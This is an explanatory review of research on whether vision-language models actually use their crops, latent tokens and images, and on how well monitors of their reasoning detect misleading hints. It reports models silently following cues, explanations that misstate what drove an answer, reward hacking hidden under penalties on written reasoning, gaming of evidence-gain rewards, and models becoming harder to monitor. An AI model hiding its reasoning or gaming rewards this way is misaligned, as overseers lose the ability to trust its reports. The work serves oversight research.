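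The factor $r$ applies to each example separately, so the weaker branch can still learn from examples where the stronger one fails. If the text score is 4 on 95% of examples and 0 on the other 5%, the average of $r$ is 0.042, and more than half of that comes from the 5%. The paired photographs in VQA v2 preserve more of the signal. When the same question has opposite answers for two pictures, a text score of +4 on one means −4 on the other, so $r$ is 0.018 for the first and 0.982 for the second. The average is 0.5 however strongly the text favours one answer.

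Other studies suggest that the shared factor is only part of the explanation. *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) found that a network recognised human actions in 72.6% of videos from the frames alone, but in only 71.4% when it also had the sound. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the network with sound did better on its training videos but worse on new ones. Networks also overfit to sound and frames at different rates, so a single training schedule suits neither.

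In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network relies on whichever input it learns from fastest. They trained a network to recognise hand gestures, with one branch for colour video and one for depth measurements, and let the branches exchange information. Cutting off the depth information reduced the colour branch's accuracy by 63%, while cutting off the colour information reduced the depth branch's accuracy by 1%. Each branch had its own loss, so the two did not share a single factor as in the simple model, although a similar competition could occur within each loss.

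Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that a simple two-branch network trained on two inputs together learns to use only one of them. It learns the input that happens to better match its branch's random starting weights, so the neglected input is not always the harder one.

These results come from classifiers with a separate branch for each input. A large vision-language model processes text and image vectors in the same layers, but part of the argument still applies. When a model learns to predict the next word, the gradient shrinks as the correct word becomes more probable, whichever channel made it probable. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts whose reward is above the group's average. If all the attempts are correct, the reward for correctness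 favours none of them. So if the model can already answer from the photograph, training does little to teach it to read crops.

*G²D* (2025) describes PMR, a method that balances inputs by speeding up the slower input's learning and restraining the dominant one. Liu and colleagues suggest that text is the dominant input in large models that zoom. They argue that early in reinforcement learning, a model reasons better in text than with crops, so it earns its rewards through text and learns to ignore the crops. They did not test this by measuring gradients or by replacing crops at different stages of training. The dominant input could instead be the photograph, since DeepEyes still answered most V\* questions correctly when its own text was false.

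### Rewards that check only the final answer

Suppose a model answers "18:00" twice, first by reading the sign in the crop, then by settling on the answer before zooming and ignoring the crop. A reward based only on the final answer scores both traces the same. Wang and colleagues propose that such rewards explain why models make zoom calls that don't affect the answer and keep zooming after they could have stopped.

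This is a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary how they were trained. There is also reason to doubt that the reward alone explains the neglect. If attempts that use the crop are right 90% of the time and the others 80%, a reward for correct answers favours using the crop, on average. It does not when both kinds of attempt are equally accurate, as when the photograph is already legible. The reward may therefore cause neglect only when an easier channel is also available.

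Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained versions of one model from the same starting point with four rewards. All four rewarded correct answers in the right format, and three added a bonus. The table gives results on V\*.

| Bonus | Crops sufficient to answer | Total crop area, as a share of the photograph | Zooms per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 15% | 1.4 |
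| For zooming at all | 7.9% | 8% | 1.0 |
| For crops that are sufficient and small | 75.9% | 4% | 1.0 |
| For crops that are sufficient, whatever their size | 58.1% | 199% | 2.0 |

The reward affects where a model zooms. With a bonus for zooming at all, the model zoomed on almost every question, but the crops were rarely useful. Liu and colleagues report replacing the crops only for the version rewarded for small, sufficient ones, so the experiment doesn't establish how much each version relied on its crops.

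Wang and colleagues call for matched training runs that vary only the reward, how it is divided among steps, or whether the model has the tool. One such experiment could start from a single model and use the same questions, number of training steps and set of random seeds, with four rewards:

- a correct answer only
- a correct answer, plus a bonus for any zoom
- a correct answer, plus a bonus of the same average size given at random
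- a correct answer, plus a bonus when the real crop helps more than an irrelevant one.

The experimenter would then replace the crops in all four models and in the starting model. If the hypothesis is right, only the last reward should clearly increase the effect of the crops' content. If the starting model already ignores its crops, reinforcement learning did not create the problem. Repeating the runs with photographs too small to read would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. If rewarding correct answers is enough to teach a model to use its crops in those runs, the legible photographs were a large part of the cause.

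### A channel that adds nothing to the input

Viveiros and colleagues changed the data in this way for latent tokens. LanteRn's ideal latents are normally a compressed copy of part of a photograph that the model can already see. As a positive control, the researchers retrained the model with that part of the photograph masked, so that only the latents held the evidence.

A more realistic test uses puzzles built from Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows shape A and a rotated copy, B. The model must apply the same rotation to a third shape, C, and choose the result from four options. The ideal latents come from a picture that shows the rotation. The model was trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on 400. The table gives percentage accuracy.

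| Source of the latents at test time | Ordinary photographs | Masked photographs | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal latents | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| The model's own | – | – | 33 |
| An unrelated picture | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Placeholders, in a separately trained model | 79 | 59 | 34 |

The model learned to depend on useful latents without any reward for using them. This supports the view that an objective based on answers is enough to make a model use a channel when the data make that channel necessary. But the model was trained by supervision on given answers, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning with tools.

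A separate problem with the rotated shapes was that the model had learned to use good latents but not to produce them. With its own latents, it scored 53 points lower than with ideal ones, and no better than the version with placeholders. Its latents were nearly identical from puzzle to puzzle and matched the right ideal latents no better than chance. One likely reason is that the model was trained to answer with ideal latents in view, but in use it builds each latent on its own earlier ones, so errors accumulate.

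Masking is useful for diagnosis but is not a complete remedy, because a model that generates its own latents can't recover a region missing from its input. A zoom tool has an advantage here because it can crop the full-size file. The latents need to hold something the model can work out but can't easily read from the picture, such as the result of a rotation or a fold. Viveiros and colleagues suggest testing a dataset by first training a version with placeholders. If that version does just as well, the helper images are not giving the model useful information.

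### Three ways to train for use

Liu and colleagues reward crops that are sufficient on their own, *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a reward for attention to the image, and Park and colleagues remove every route from the image to the answer except the one through the latent state. The three methods apply to different channels, so the accuracy figures below are not a ranking.

| Method | Accuracy | Comparison model | Main costs |
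|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient crops | 91.1% on V\* | 85.9%, Pixel-Reasoner | A judge model with 72 billion parameters; training on 16 GPUs |
| Attention reward | 51.3% on average over seven benchmarks | 49.2%, same method without this reward | Marked regions for 19,200 examples; an extra pass per attempt in training |
| No bypass | 81.2% on V\* | 80.6%, ordinary training on the same data | A change to the architecture, fitted to each base model |

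**Sufficient crops.** For each attempt, Liu and colleagues give the crops to a judge without the rest of the photograph. The total reward is

$$r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5 \times r_{\text{sufficient}} \times r_{\text{small}}$$

Here $r_{\text{sufficient}}$ is 1 if the judge answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The last term, $r_{\text{small}}$, is the average number of image tokens across attempts at the same question divided by the number in this attempt, capped at 2. A sufficient crop half the average size therefore gets a bonus of 1, and one twice the average size gets 0.25.

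The training improved the crops much more than it increased their influence. On V\*, the crops were sufficient nearly twice as often as Pixel-Reasoner's. But accuracy fell by only 3.7 points when Liu and colleagues moved the crops, 3.1 when they replaced them with noise, and 2.6 when they masked the relevant object. Only the first drop is statistically significant. Planted errors in the text lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, more than twice the drop in Pixel-Reasoner. Information from the crops may have reached the answer through the text, and the crop tests could have missed this.

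**Attention.** *Faithful-MR1* concerns the input image and has two stages. The model first learns to produce a special marker before it reasons, and to direct about 80% of the marker's attention to the part of the image that matters. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the researchers process each response twice, once with the real image and once with the relevant regions masked. For the token at position $t$, they measure

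$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t)$$

where $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ are the model's next-token probabilities with the real and masked images. Tokens with a high $D_t$ depend on the masked regions. A correct response earns a bonus if these tokens give the image, on average, more than twice as much attention as the other tokens do.

This reward uses an intervention, masking, to identify the tokens that depend on the image, but it then rewards attention, which is a weak guide to causal effect. The best evidence that the model uses the image is its result on DynaMath, which presents each mathematics problem in ten visual variants. The model answered all ten correctly for 26.8% of problems, compared with 24.2% without the attention reward and 22.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The weight on the attention reward has to be small. In tests on a smaller model, a weight of 0.1 made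 answers more consistent across the variants, but a weight of 1 made them less consistent than having no attention reward.

The more direct evidence is weaker. A judge model read responses to 788 geometry and other mathematics problems and checked which key visual facts each response stated and relied on. The trained model relied on 66.7% of the facts it stated correctly, up from 63.3% in the base model, but it stated only 61.3% of the key facts, down from 65.2%. Multiplying the two rates shows that both models stated and relied on about 41% of the key facts, so the higher rate of use came from stating fewer facts.

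**No bypass.** Park and colleagues built a model called CVRR, which works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes the question and image through its first 21 layers. By then, the vectors at the question's words hold most of the relevant image information.
2. One layer with a small trainable addition updates those question vectors three times, rereading the same image vectors each time.
3. The program discards the image vectors and everything else computed from the image, apart from the updated question vectors.
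4. The remaining layers produce the answer from those vectors and a version of the question processed without the image.

Training uses only the correct answers. Information from the image can reach the answer only through the latent state, so the model has to use that state. When Park and colleagues retrained six other latent-token systems under the same constraint, all six failed. Four of them are shown below. An MMVP pair counts only if the model answers the question correctly for both pictures.

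| System | V\* normally | V\* with no bypass | MMVP pairs with no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 81.2% | 35.6% | 0.7% |
| Monet | 79.1% | 36.1% | 2.0% |
| UniVLR | 82.7% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| HyLaR | 75.9% | 39.8% | 2.7% |
| CVRR | – | 81.2% | 52.7% |

The V\* scores are close to the 35.6% that the base model scores without the image, so the retrained systems were getting almost nothing from the image. Closing the bypass forces the answer to come through the latents but doesn't ensure that they carry useful information. CVRR avoids this problem mainly through its starting point. When Park and colleagues started it from text-only question vectors instead, accuracy fell to 37.2%, even though it could still reread the image vectors.

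The repeated reading also matters. A version retrained without it scored 12.0 points lower on V\* and 34.7 points lower on MMVP pairs. Another test kept the MMVP question the same but swapped in the final state from the other picture, which reduced accuracy on individual questions from 73.3% to 26.7%. This is much stronger evidence of use than the other two methods provide. However, accuracy improved little. CVRR answered one more V\* question correctly than the same base model after ordinary training on the same data. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, it scored 4.1 points below the untrained base model, though ordinary training lowered the score by 6.1 points.

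### When forcing use is worthwhile

An unused channel can be harmless, and a second route to the answer can be useful. When Park and colleagues replaced CVRR's final state with noise, accuracy was 35.6%. Restoring the image information that the model normally discards raised it to 44.5%. Park and colleagues argue for closing this bypass only when someone wants to claim that the answer depends on the latent computation.

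If a channel's only problem is that it uses too many tokens, using it less is a simpler remedy than making the answer depend on it. Wang and colleagues found that tools used far more tokens and often added little accuracy. They suggest letting a model skip the zoom when it is already confident, and stopping it before late zooms do harm. In ToolGate's experiment, skipping most calls did not lower accuracy, which suggests that this can work.

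Forcing a model to use a channel is also a bad idea when the channel's content is unreliable. ThinkMorph's drawings made its answers worse on V\*, so training it to rely on them more would probably make the answers even worse unless the drawings improved.

Rewarding a model for using a channel can also fail to make the model use it. When Liu and colleagues rewarded sufficient crops without limiting their size, the model learned to request the whole photograph, usually twice. The whole photograph was sufficient, as the reward required, but it added no close-up detail. Similarly, a model could earn a bonus for attending to the image at the right tokens even if its later layers didn't use the information.

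Wang and colleagues suggest rewarding individual zooms by their Visual Evidence Gain. This would measure a crop's effect more directly, but a model could raise its score just by doing worse with irrelevant crops. Suppose the correct option's lead is 0.9 after either a real crop or an irrelevant one, so the gain is zero. If training lowers the lead after irrelevant crops to 0.2, the gain rises to 0.7, although the model is no better with real crops and much worse when the tool fails. A developer who trains on such a reward should check that accuracy with the tool has risen relative to accuracy without it, and that the model can still answer from the photograph when a crop is wrong.

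## What this means for monitoring

A model can use every channel in its trace and still be hard to monitor. A monitor is a person or program that reads a trace and judges something about the model's behaviour, such as whether a misleading hint changed its answer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

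Suppose a monitor reads the bakery model's text, which includes the sentence "the sign reads 18:00". The monitor can check from the text alone whether the answer matches that sentence. If it also has the photograph or the crop, it can check whether the sentence is true. But it still can't tell whether the model took the time from the crop, the photograph or a caption, because all three could lead to the same trace, so it has to guess. Researchers measure how accurate these guesses are by planting a known cause.

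### Scoring a monitor

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a score that several later studies have adopted. The experimenter adds something to the model's input, such as a hint that the answer is B. A monitor then reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score combines two rates:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags.
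- *Specificity* is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged.

In its simplest form, the score is the product of sensitivity and specificity. A monitor that flags 60% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Flagging answers by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, and one that flags nothing has a sensitivity of zero, so both score 0.

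*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the full formula, which has two specificities:

$$\text{score} = \text{sensitivity} \times \sqrt{\text{specificity with the hint} \times \text{specificity without it}}$$

The monitor has to clear runs in which the model saw the hint but didn't choose B. It also has to clear runs without a hint, even though the experimenter falsely tells it that there was one. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) explains that the square root penalises a monitor that clears the easy runs without a hint but flags too many of the harder runs with one. For example, a monitor that clears 100% of the easy runs and 49% of the harder ones has a combined specificity of only 0.7.

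The same paper shows why sensitivity alone is not enough. In one of its three settings, the monitor detected an influence more often when the prompt stated it openly than when the prompt only implied it. It also raised more false alarms, and the scores for the two kinds of prompt were almost equal, at 0.486 and 0.496. In the other two settings, the monitor seldom found any sign of an implied influence in the reasoning.

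### Which answers did the hint cause?

An experimenter who sees the model choose B after a hint doesn't know whether it would have chosen B anyway. Suppose it chooses B in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The hint must then have caused at least 40 of the 50 hinted answers, or 80%. In general, this minimum share is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint.

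Guan and colleagues divide the monitor's observed sensitivity by $R$ and cap the result at 1. If the monitor flags 30 of the 50 hinted answers, its observed sensitivity is 0.6 and its corrected sensitivity is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This correction assumes that all 30 flags fell on the 40 answers that the hint caused. In the worst case, 10 of the flags fell on answers that the model would have given anyway, so the monitor caught only 20 of the 40, a sensitivity of 0.5.

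Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that these are the limits. If $s$ is the observed sensitivity, the monitor's true detection rate for answers that the hint caused lies between

$$\frac{s + R - 1}{R} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s}{R}$$

with neither limit allowed to leave the range from 0 to 1. The standard correction therefore gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt.

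| | Sensitivity | Score at a specificity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Observed | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Upper limit, the standard correction | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe in its reasoning how it used information in the prompt. On logic problems with a suggested answer, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points, while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. This can happen when a hint's effect shrinks, because a smaller $R$ moves the two limits apart. The limits are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so such a test works best with hints that point to answers the model would not otherwise choose.

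The correction also raises the score a monitor gets by guessing. A coin toss has a corrected sensitivity of 0.625 and scores 0.31 when $R$ is 0.8, and it scores 0.5 when $R$ is 0.5. The usual chance level of 0.25 holds only when the hint caused every hinted answer, so a study with weak hints should report the chance level for its own value of $R$.

### Telling text from image

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used the score to test whether a monitor can tell when text has overridden a picture. They chose mathematics problems contained entirely in an image, so the only informative text in the prompt was a hint favouring a wrong option. The hint presented this option as the opinion of a Stanford professor, the user's guess, a line of debugging output, or the result of bribing a staff member. They ran each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without, and kept only problems that the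 model usually solved without help. Every hint except the debugging output consistently changed answers.

A second model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then monitored the reasoning in two tasks. In one, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the first model. In the other, it was told nothing about hints and judged whether the first model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

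For models with ordinary instruction tuning, the question about text and image worked better. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, wrote that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without mentioning the hint. The monitor looking for a hint classified the model as having ignored it, while the monitor asked about text and image flagged that the answer did not follow from the model's work on the diagram.

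The result was reversed for models trained to reason at length. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out a length of 2√3 from a diagram and confirmed it with a second method, but then answered 6 because the professor cited in the hint had. A monitor looking for a hint can find the mention of the professor in the text, but one that isn't told about the hint has to detect that those few lines outweighed a long and mostly sound analysis of the diagram. Without that information, the monitor often accepted such traces as genuine visual reasoning.

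The task's wording may add to the difficulty. Most of that trace relies on the image, and only the last step relies on the text, so a monitor that answers "mainly the image" describes the reasoning correctly but is wrong about what decided the answer. Asking the monitor what would have changed the final answer might work better, though the study did not test this.

Changing the monitor didn't help. InternVL3-38B was about as good at detecting hints but worse at telling text from image for every monitored model. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original monitor. Much more capable models now exist, so these results don't rule out a monitor that can do the task. Telling text from image is the more realistic task, because someone monitoring a deployed model seldom knows what misleading cue to look for. It was also hardest when the monitored model was reasoning-trained,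 and people usually monitor such models this way.

Most hints had similar effects whether the researchers wrote them in the prompt or inside the image. The exception was the debugging hint, which seldom worked in the prompt but did change answers when it was part of the image. A monitor therefore also needs to see any writing in the images.

### Cues in the picture

Models are less likely to mention a cue when it is part of a picture. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, showed models photographs with boxes around two objects and asked which object was closer to the camera. They prepared two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with the same cue favouring the wrong answer. Each cue in the text had a rough equivalent in the image:

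| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | The same kind of hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

When a cue changed a model's answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning gave the cue as a reason. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning cited the cue far more often than the others, which almost never did. But they mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned a box's thickness or an object's position.

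Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it sounds like a reasonable basis for an answer. Results from two sets of ordinary photographs fit this idea. All the models acknowledged using the background to tell water birds from land birds. Many mentioned a person's gender when judging whether the person's hair was blond, but none acknowledged using it. This explanation remains a hypothesis. A thicker box might make an object look more prominent, in which case the model might have no separate cue to report.

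Abrupt switches between answers could help a monitor when the trace doesn't mention the cue. In some traces, the model reasoned towards the right answer and then gave the wrong one. This happened more often when the cue favoured the wrong answer. It was less common with image cues than with text cues, so the warning sign is weaker for image cues, where monitors need it most. The comparison is also limited because OpenAI provided only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of cues.

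### Mentioning cues more and resisting them less

A model that openly mentions misleading cues is not necessarily safer than one that doesn't. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond What They Say*, using pictures of coloured polygons and questions such as what colour the eight-sided one was. They first added marks to the picture that suggested a wrong option, then added a written hint for the same option as well. For each model, the table includes only scenes it had answered correctly without cues. An error means the model chose the suggested option, and a silent error is one where its explanation mentioned no cue.

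| Model | Scenes | Errors, image cue | Errors, both cues | Silent errors, image cue | Silent errors, both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 (88%) | 49 (98%) | 40 (80%) | 6 (12%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (17%) | 24 (50%) | 2 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (94%) | 33 (100%) | 4 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) | 7 (39%) | 11 (61%) |

In the first three models, the extra hint led to more errors and fewer silent ones. A developer who tracked only silent errors would have concluded that these models had improved.

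The explanations were also less complete than they looked. Of Qwen2.5-VL's 49 errors with both cues, 35 explanations mentioned only the text cue, three only the image cue, five both and six neither. The model mentioned the image cue in 7 of 50 responses when it was the only cue and in 8 of 50 when the text cue was also present, so nearly all of the apparent gain in openness came from mentions of the text cue. A monitor that reads one of those 35 explanations could conclude that the text cue caused the error. But the image cue alone caused the same error in 44 of the 50 scenes, so removing the text cue would have prevented few of the errors.

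The samples are small, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not choose their main comparison in advance. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL's 10-point rise in errors runs from 2 to 18 points, but it includes zero after correction for all their comparisons. The 68-point fall in this model's silent errors is much better supported, but it may not carry over to other tasks. On photographs with recoloured objects, both kinds of error rose in all four models. Qwen2.5-VL's errors there rose from 19 to 57 out of 68, and at least 49 of the 57 were silent.

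Asking a model to acknowledge cues doesn't reliably prevent errors either. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues, its silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, but it still made 39 errors in total. On 65 of the recoloured photographs, errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same instruction.

### Why use and monitorability need separate evidence

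An audit measures which channels a model uses, while a monitoring test measures what a reader can infer from them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that good results on one don't establish good results on the other, and they support this with two case studies.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the reasoning step had a causal role. Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, but their majority verdict was right 42% of the time.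 Grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, they accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two people with the same information agreed moderately well, so the graders' failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

In the other study, an expert's supposed opinion led the same model to choose wrong answers. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases. But every influenced answer was the hinted option and every other answer was correct, so a rule based only on the final answer would have done just as well. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning was useful. Seven methods for finding a compact part of the network responsible for the hint's effect all failed.

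The argument is sound, but the case studies only partly support it. The security study changed internal vectors rather than the written reasoning, and its effect was not much larger than that of random directions. In the hint study, failing to find a compact mechanism doesn't mean that the reasoning was unfaithful. METR's experiment is a clearer example of monitoring without faithfulness, because a monitor could detect that a model had used a clue even when the model misreported where its idea came from. Reasoning can also be faithful but unmonitored, as in mazes, where ThinkMorph's drawings determine its answers but a monitor that reads only text would miss them.

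Text can also have a large effect on the answer without revealing much about the reasons for it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took explanations that Qwen2.5-VL had written without cues and inserted them into runs with misleading cues. The number of correct answers rose from 3 to 30 out of 50. Inserting only the earlier answer raised it to 38, while inserting the explanation without the answer produced only 1 correct answer. The editing also removed some specific details, so this last result may understate the value of the reasoning. Still, most of the influence seems to have come from naming an answer, so a monitor that studied the rest of the explanation might learn little about what drove the choice.

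Li and colleagues accept the objection that imperfect monitoring is still useful, and ask only that researchers state which monitor they tested, on what task, and against what baseline. They also accept that better monitors could close the gap, but point out that a better monitor may succeed by looking at the answer alone, and its success would then not show whether the reasoning is faithful. Once monitors surpass human experts, agreement with people will no longer be enough to validate them. Testing a claimed security flaw, for example, would require running the exploit.

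A further objection is that use and monitorability are related in practice. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that models find it harder to evade monitors when a task requires them to work through it in writing. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down its steps, the text has to contain some of the computation. Evidence that a model needs a channel is therefore a good reason to monitor it, though it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will understand the channel's contents.

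### Recent findings on written reasoning

The connection between use and monitorability helps less as models need to write less. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, one model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

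In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's researchers tracked how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Better text prediction in early training and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their text. OpenAI's report on its Astra model, quoted in the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, found lower monitorability than in earlier models.

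Penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning can encourage it to hide reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. Baker and colleagues found this in 2025, as Fu and colleagues note.

Rewards that depend on written reasoning don't always do visible damage. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning while training some models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

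Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues tried three methods that encourage a model to describe how a hint or other added information affected it, and all three generally raised the monitorability scores. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. In tests, it improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. But Fu and colleagues point out that such a reward can also favour information unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect.

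### Setting up a monitor for a mixed trace

The first step is to find out which channels determine the answer on the task being monitored, since results from another task or model are a poor guide. For example, a team monitoring a model that reads shop signs should test it on questions about shop signs, replacing the photograph, the crops and the written reasoning. The test should also include questions with misleading cues, because a channel that makes little difference on ordinary questions may still be able to change an answer.

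The monitor then needs access to the channels that affect the answer. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found that monitorability was much lower when the monitor had only the final response than when it had access to the reasoning. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a monitor that examines the input image together with the question, the written reasoning and the answer. It checks for unsafe content rather than which channel decided the answer, but a monitor for either purpose can receive images in the same way. For models that zoom or draw, the monitor should also receive the crops and drawings.

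Giving a monitor the images doesn't ensure that it uses them. The monitor is often a vision-language model too, and may neglect images just as the monitored model does. A simple check is to give it a trace in which the text reads "18:00" but the crop clearly shows 16:00. If it doesn't detect the conflict, its approval of other traces is weak evidence that their text matches their images.

Channels that the monitor can't read should appear in its report as uncovered. Latent tokens are the clearest case. Written reasoning can also be partly uncovered, because some companies release only a summary, which may leave out doubts and changes of mind. A report for the bakery model might look like this, with invented results:

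| Channel | Effect on answers | What the monitor receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Large | The full image | Covered |
| Written reasoning | Moderate | The full text | Covered |
| Crops | Large when the sign is small | Nothing | Uncovered until the monitor receives them |
| Latent tokens | Under 3 points of accuracy | Nothing it can read | Uncovered |

If an unreadable channel has only a small effect on a model's answers, it can matter only a little on the questions tested, but it is still unreadable. Several of the systems that Viveiros and colleagues tested did about as well without their latent tokens. For such models, the simplest solution may be to switch the latent tokens off.

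Li and colleagues recommend recording, for each link between model, trace, answer and monitor, whether the evidence supports it, the evidence fails to support it, or it is only assumed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. When several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. For instance, if the monitor never received the crops, a more capable monitor won't help.

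The team should repeat the audit and the monitoring test whenever developers retrain the model or change its tools or instructions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can alter written reasoning even when no reward depends on it directly. For example, training that makes final answers look better may also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. The team should use the same questions, replacements and monitor each time, so that a change in the results reflects a change in the model. They should also measure the hint's effect again. If the retrained model follows hints less often, the standard score can rise even though the monitor doesn't catch a larger share of the hinted answers.
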